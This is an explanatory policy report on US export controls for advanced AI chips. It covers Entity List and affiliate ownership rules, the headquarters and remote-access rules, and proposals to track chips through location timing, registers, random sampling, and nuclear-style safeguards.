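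The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. That would be enough for about a million units of Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei had probably stockpiled them before TSMC cut off Sophgo.

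The American government responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nanometers or less to China, as Harrison (2024) describes in *The Chip Blockade Tightens*. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also listed 16 companies, nearly all of them connected to Sophgo, partly because they posed a risk of diversion to Huawei. The entries in its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cover offices in cities from Beijing to Xiamen and two companies in Singapore.

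On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) explains that a foundry needs a license for certain advanced chips unless an approved designer vouches that they are below the limit, or the foundry or an approved packaging company outside China confirms this by counting their transistors. The foundry can tell how many transistors a chip has even if the customer lies about its connections to Huawei.

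Requiring foundries to make extra checks was a better response to the Sophgo case than listing more names, but the requirement may not have lasted. According to Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, former State Department official Chris McGuire argued in May 2026 that foundries were no longer obliged to make these checks.

### The 50 percent test

On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced the "legally distinct" standard with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The Treasury Department already used a similar test for financial sanctions.

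Stakes held by different listed owners add up. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a buyer and another owns 25 percent, their combined 55 percent brings the buyer under the rule. A company covered through its owners also counts as a listed owner of the companies below it. Suppose a listed company owns half of company B, which owns half of company C:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent

The rule covers C, in which the listed company's economic share is only a quarter, but it would not cover a company in which the listed company directly held 49 percent. Inspur's reported 33 percent stake in Aivres was also below the limit, and the rule applied only to foreign affiliates anyway.

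WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, estimated that the rule affected more than 20,000 entities, including some that had closed, and increased the number of listed companies more than fifteenfold. But Kharon, which also sells screening data, counted 3,396 parties on the list before the change, and 20,000 is about six times that. WireScreen probably started from a smaller group, such as the Chinese companies on the list. Both firms profit when exporters worry about ownership. Even so, the scale of the estimate helps explain why BIS wanted an automatic rule. BIS added 142 names to the list in 2025, and at that pace, listing 20,000 affiliates one by one would take about 140 years.

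### What exporters had to find out

Exporters had to do this tracing themselves. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but not how much, the seller had to determine the share or apply for a license, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule*. If several listed companies owned the customer, the restrictions on the most restricted owner applied, according to Mondaq.

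The listed owner is often several steps up the ownership chain from the buyer. In September 2025 BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, which makes engineering software, and one of its direct subsidiaries. Kharon then identified several unlisted companies one level further down that had worked for years with important military customers. A search of only a buyer's immediate shareholders would have missed the connection.

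The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected few of these searches to end in a license application. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that a year without the rule would mean 245 fewer applications, less than 1 percent of the 30,500 BIS handled that year. The number is probably so small, despite the thousands of companies affected, because many affiliates buy nothing subject to American export controls and many sellers would drop a doubtful customer before spending weeks on a license they expected BIS to refuse. BIS's workload would therefore reflect little of the cost.

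Owners could also reduce their stakes by selling or handing over shares. Kharon found British records showing that one man transferred full ownership of a company to two close associates on October 1, 2025, two days after BIS announced the rule. The rule may have prompted the transfer, but he had been transferring other companies since 2022.

### Suspended in a trade truce

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. A temporary license that allowed some sales to affiliates during the first 60 days had not yet expired, so parts of the rule never took effect.

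In return, China suspended a near-total ban on sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. It also suspended restrictions on 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity list", according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

In November 2026 both governments briefly extended the arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. It gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the change to the truce. China extended the relief for the 11 companies by the same two months, and its suspension of the metals ban runs until January 27, 2027, according to Wang's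 *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). BIS had announced no further change by early December 2026. Unless it acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return after January 10.

### Asking where the parent company is based

For advanced chips, BIS has a simpler rule that doesn't depend on the Entity List. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send these chips, or computers that contain them, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An exporter therefore needs a license to send them to a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, even though Alibaba isn't on the Entity List.

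In 2025, many exporters became unsure whether this requirement still existed. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the fastest chips to a different section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some companies concluded that the older requirement no longer applied either. Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Blackwell chips on that basis.

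On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that the 2023 requirement still applied. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added. BIS let genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice, and pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

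### Whether the requirement had lapsed

BIS has the better legal argument. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* points out that the May 2025 announcement neither rescinded the Diffusion Rule nor changed any earlier license requirement. But the confusion was understandable, because BIS had combined old and new requirements in one rule, promised not to enforce the new ones, and waited a year to explain publicly which were which.

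The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, was harsher. Its *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) treats the guidance as an admission that American firms had sold chips illicitly for over a year. The guidance doesn't prove that, although its permission to keep using existing chips suggests BIS knew some had arrived without licenses. FDD also cites a surge in orders to Southeast Asia, but a data center construction boom there could account for much of it.

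Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. The letter supports BIS's claim that it always considered the requirement in force, but also shows that BIS could have told other companies. Server makers and distributors sell most of Nvidia's data-center chips, and a private letter to Nvidia might not have reached them.

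Nobody has established how many chips went through the gap. Reuters cited one unnamed person in the supply chain who put the figure in the hundreds of thousands. Even 200,000 Blackwell chips would have the computing power of more than 400,000 H100s, well over half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China.

The guidance also did not restrict purchases inside the United States, because the requirement covers only foreign destinations. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on Aivres and on RiCloud AI, a San Jose company whose parent is based in Shenzhen. Nvidia accepted RiCloud as a partner about ten weeks after its founding. According to Faisal (2026, *CBS Investigation*), RiCloud later agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky. CBS noted that the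 US government had not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

### Comparing the three rules

| | Entity List by name | Affiliates Rule | Headquarters rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller must find out | Whether the buyer's name or address is on the list | Who owns the buyer, through every layer | Where the buyer's ultimate parent is based |
| Goods covered | Usually everything under American export law | The same goods as the owner's listing | Advanced chips and computers that contain them |
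| Easiest way around it | Buy through an unlisted company | Reduce the listed owner's share below 50 percent | Buy inside the United States, or rent |
| Effect of relations with Beijing | More than 100 listings on hold in June 2026 | Suspended since November 2025 | No formal suspension |

Software can cheaply check the name on every order. Tracing ownership costs far more, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the price of the good. A search costing a few hundred dollars would be trivial for a $281,000 AI server but could use up the profit on a $17,000 batch of ordinary microchips. The Affiliates Rule required such searches for both. The headquarters rule limits them to expensive products, and the seller usually has to find out only where the customer's parent is based, which most sellers can do for a large customer.

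A name list is the easiest rule to evade, as Nettrix showed. An ownership test is harder, because a parent that sells half its shares loses profits and possibly control, unless it sells to friendly buyers. A headquarters test is harder still for a company the size of Alibaba or ByteDance, though a small start-up can more easily put a Singaporean company at the top of its ownership chain. None of the three rules would have exposed Sophgo, whose name and Chinese headquarters were never secret. TSMC needed to know how fast the chip was and who would use it.

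Bargaining with China has weakened the name list as well as the Affiliates Rule. In June 2026 the administration was delaying the listing of more than 100 Chinese companies that the agencies had already approved, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Existing entries are better protected than the Affiliates Rule, because removing a company requires a unanimous committee, whereas BIS suspended the whole rule with one notice and no public comment.

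The headquarters rule has survived the truce, though Chinese companies would benefit greatly from its suspension. Beijing may have had less reason to demand a formal change because the rule covers fewer goods than the Affiliates Rule and Chinese companies could rent the chips they were unable to buy. The headquarters rule is the best of the three for AI servers because it is easy to apply and large Chinese companies can't escape it by changing a name or selling some shares. BIS still needs the name list for companies such as Huawei, which it wants to cut off from ordinary goods as well as advanced chips.

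## The November 2026 rule and chip location checks: policing data centers instead of shipments

Under the headquarters rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. Until November 2026, the same company could rent identical chips from a Malaysian firm without anyone needing a license. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, closes part of that gap by making the license requirement depend on who uses a data center as well as who owns it.

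BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. It also reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years, so politics probably explains the timing better than any new discovery.

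### Two license requirements

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur orders 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The server maker now needs a license simply because the chips are going to Malaysia. Shipments to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. If the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the exporter can skip the license but must file monthly reports.

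This requirement might have changed the Supermicro case. Company-1 was in Southeast Asia, so its supplier would probably have had to apply to BIS before shipping the first server. A forged lease could still have fooled the reviewers, but they could have asked for a pre-license check.

The other requirement applies in every country. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will be used in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 combined TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. If the Kuala Lumpur company plans to rent half its chips to Alibaba, the sale needs a license under this requirement too, and would need one even if the data center were in Japan. BIS reviews these applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

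American export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a supplier can't avoid the control by building the chips into a server abroad.

The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip is not a restricted data-center chip. The remaining options depend on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. Chris McGuire argued in May 2026 that the foundry checks had lapsed. Whether or not they had, they are in force now.

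### Ninety-five servers

For the H100 and the H200, which have the same TPP, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed it

The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and 334 chips are enough.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
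| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| GB200, in 72-chip racks | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |

Ninety-five H200 servers draw about a megawatt, roughly 1 percent of the power that all the servers sold to Company-1 would have needed. DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese laboratory that stayed just below the threshold would need at least 2.7 times as long to do the same work.

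The threshold doesn't rise as chips improve. A single 72-chip rack a little more than four times as fast as today's would exceed it. BIS would then face the problem that Congress created in 1997, when it fixed the threshold for computer visits at 2,000 MTOPS.

A customer could also divide its rentals among several operators. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It is less clear how the limit applies to a Chinese company that rents 750 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. Splitting the work this way would be awkward for training but much easier for running a finished model. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models abroad.

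The introduction to the rule also leaves unclear whether BIS would add together the computing power of several Chinese tenants in one building. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If BIS counted each customer separately, an operator could host ten Chinese tenants with 700 H100s each without reaching the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up computing power in public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

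### Why renting a computer was not an export

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export requires something controlled to cross a border, such as a machine, a copy of a program or technical know-how. A customer who logs in to a distant computer sends a job and gets back an answer, but the chips do not move. BIS took the same view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

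The new rule's license requirement still attaches to the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. American export rules already count a change of use or user within one foreign country as an "in-country transfer". If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to Alibaba, its owner or operator needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved. This applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale.

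Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it. A Chinese company can still rent computing power below the threshold, or any amount for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that shoppers and social media users see. It can apparently also still rent chips in Texas, because the rule concerns foreign data centers and a chip that stays in Texas has not been exported. American investigators can at least subpoena a Texan operator's records.

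Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, they "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on operators that plan to expand, but those whose buildings are already full have less reason to give up a paying tenant.

Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of older data centers that rented computing power to Chinese companies. Operators who relied on BIS's advice would have a strong complaint if it now treated those rentals as violations.

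### Knowing a future tenant

The exporter's duty depends on what it knows when it makes the sale. As in other catch-all controls, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers and check whether Chinese companies indirectly own or control those customers.

For a large project, the exporter can often find out who will use the chips. Lenders usually want a signed tenant before they finance a data center, so the operator knows who will use most of the chips before ordering them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or canceled after the rule, which suggests many operators knew they had Chinese customers. A server maker can ask to see the main rental contracts, and a refusal would be a red flag.

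Small or later customers are harder to check. A server maker can't know who will rent the chips in two years, so the operator has to watch for changes after delivery. But the operator may see only a Singaporean company that resells computing power. Avellar writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that ownership checks can expose concealed links before a sale but are no use for ongoing monitoring.

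The exemption for recommender systems will be the hardest part to check, because it depends on what the chips are used for and not on who the customer is. ByteDance recommends videos and also develops language models, and it can switch a chip from one job to the other in minutes. An operator that respects its customers' privacy may be unable to tell which job a chip is doing. An inspector looking at the racks would see nothing wrong, as Commerce found with fast computers in the 1990s.

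BIS will therefore depend on contracts, payment records and customer lists held by foreign companies. It has no direct power over many of them, but it can refuse them more chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions and other penalties. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). How far the rule closes them depends on whether BIS asks for these records. Until at least 2024, the agency had never brought a case based on the "high probability" test.

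### Timing a chip's reply

None of these requirements helps BIS find chips that smugglers have already moved. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If they were all in H100-type servers drawing 10 kilowatts each, they would fill about 150,000 servers, or 1.2 million chips. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the end of 2025 was the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s.

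One way to look for missing chips is to make each chip show roughly where it is. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, and have to go both ways:

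maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The signature stops him from using an ordinary laptop in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China, unless he can extract the secret key.

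A chip can fail the test even when it is where it is supposed to be. If a congested or roundabout connection delays its reply to 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometers of the landmark, a range that includes southern China. More landmarks near the data center would reduce these false alarms.

Avellar considers this method relatively inexpensive because current chips can already prove their identity. Its main weakness is that it gives little information about chips in transit or storage. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 allegedly kept thousands of dummy servers in warehouses, where no chip would have been expected to respond. Still, thousands of chips failing to respond for months could have prompted an earlier visit. The method also does not address renting, because a chip in Malaysia responds the same way whether a local bank or a Chinese laboratory is using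 it.

Avellar recommends timed signals first, then a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than travel but easier to stage, and a dishonest operator could use AI to generate a false feed. Independent auditors accredited by BIS could make some of the visits. Accreditation would matter because prosecutors allege that a Supermicro manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

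### Registers and random samples

A chip register would list each accelerator's identity, owner and location, and owners would have to report a sale or move, much as car owners do. Storing the data would be simple, because Nvidia and AMD sell only about 5 million accelerators a year to outside customers. The register would be most useful if it identified each chip by the key built into it. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro smugglers used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers, but moving a sticker would not have given a dummy server a working chip's key.

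With a register, BIS could see which customers own the most chips without having its specialists search shipping records by hand. The register would also show when two owners claimed the same chip. But it would contain only what owners report, so someone would have to check the entries against the machines. The MKS transducer case showed how long false customer names can go undetected when the paperwork looks sound.

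Random sampling makes that comparison affordable, as it does for finding dummy servers at a single site. If *D* of the *N* chips on a register are missing, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them when they check about:

3 × *N* ÷ *D* chips

If 50,000 of 5 million chips are missing, inspectors can detect the loss by checking a sample of 300. Even if each of those 300 chips were in a different building, this would take about a sixth as many visits as the 1,786 post-shipment verifications BIS carried out in fiscal 2025. Detecting that 758 H100s are missing, enough to exceed the new threshold, would require checking about 19,800 chips. Sampling can therefore reveal large-scale smuggling, but it would usually miss a single cluster.

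The sample is reliable only if owners cannot choose which chips inspectors see and inspectors arrive before anyone can borrow or relabel machines. In China, surprise visits would be impossible because the commerce ministry has a role in arranging them.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an option for customers. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to use it. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software can track processors for American government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The new requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but not every university or reseller. A smuggler could register as a neocloud and never switch the software on, and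 Nvidia would then have to notice that it was not running and stop selling to the smuggler.

The industry had earlier been less confident. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposals for mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement later that month makes it easier to believe.

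The proposals in dispute came from the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the court unsealed the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. Commerce could choose among options including location signals, company attestations and on-site audits.

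In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal background, criticizes the bill's one-year deadline and its use of the word "periodic" to describe audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The criticism is sound, though the word "periodic" would still allow Commerce to make unannounced visits. The deadline is also a maximum, but agencies often use all the time they get.

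As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill by October. Congressional leaders then agreed to add the act to the final version, and on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, Faisal reports. Both houses still had to pass the final text and the President had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances were good.

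The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips abroad. A statute would protect these restrictions better than the November remote-access rule does, because BIS could suspend that rule with one notice, as it did with the Affiliates Rule during trade talks.

### Tracking chips like uranium

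A broader version of these ideas appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Governments would know where the chips are, record transfers and confirm the disposal of old ones.

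*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, opposes the wider idea of governing AI on the nuclear model. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear fission's main geopolitical use is weapons. It also argues that AI has no scarce input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, it argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The commentary favors building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for technology that many countries already have.

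IAEA practice gives the proposal some support. Inspectors test samples rather than every item, and they choose the sample size based on how much missing material they want to be able to detect. The agency makes about 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year, less than twice the number of BIS's post-shipment verifications. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material because each chip can be identified individually, while measurements at a plant that processes uranium powder always have some error.

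The IAEA also allows for ordinary uses. Uranium is used as ballast and as shielding for medical equipment, and a government can ask the agency to exempt limited quantities, such as up to ten tons of natural uranium. A chip register could exempt gaming cards in the same way. The point about scarce inputs is also weaker than it looks, because many countries have uranium ore. Weapons material is scarce because few countries can enrich uranium, just as few companies can make advanced chips.

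Because the value of AI increases gradually, chips can be worth tracking without safeguards as strict as those for nuclear material. The IAEA tries to catch the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium. Losing track of 758 H100s would do far less harm, so chip inspectors could accept misses that nuclear inspectors could not. Checking a sample of a few hundred chips could therefore be worthwhile even though it would overlook small thefts.

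The nuclear model fits poorly when chips can be misused without being moved. To make a bomb from a reactor's fuel, someone has to remove the fuel, and inspectors can find it missing. But a Chinese laboratory can train an AI model in a Malaysian data center while every chip stays in its rack and passes its location checks. To detect this, an inspector would have to examine the customer's records or computing work, whereas IAEA inspectors don't have to examine how a reactor's electricity is used.

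Getting inspectors into data centers is the other difficulty. BIS could license chips only to data centers that accept unannounced visits, a bargain like the one that gets IAEA inspectors into most countries, and many operators in Malaysia or Brazil would probably agree. China, which limits the IAEA to sites it volunteers, would be much less likely to agree. Avellar suggests that countries could use the same verification methods to monitor a future international agreement on AI. Without an agreement that includes China, a register could show that chips had disappeared from Malaysia, but inspectors could not follow them into China.
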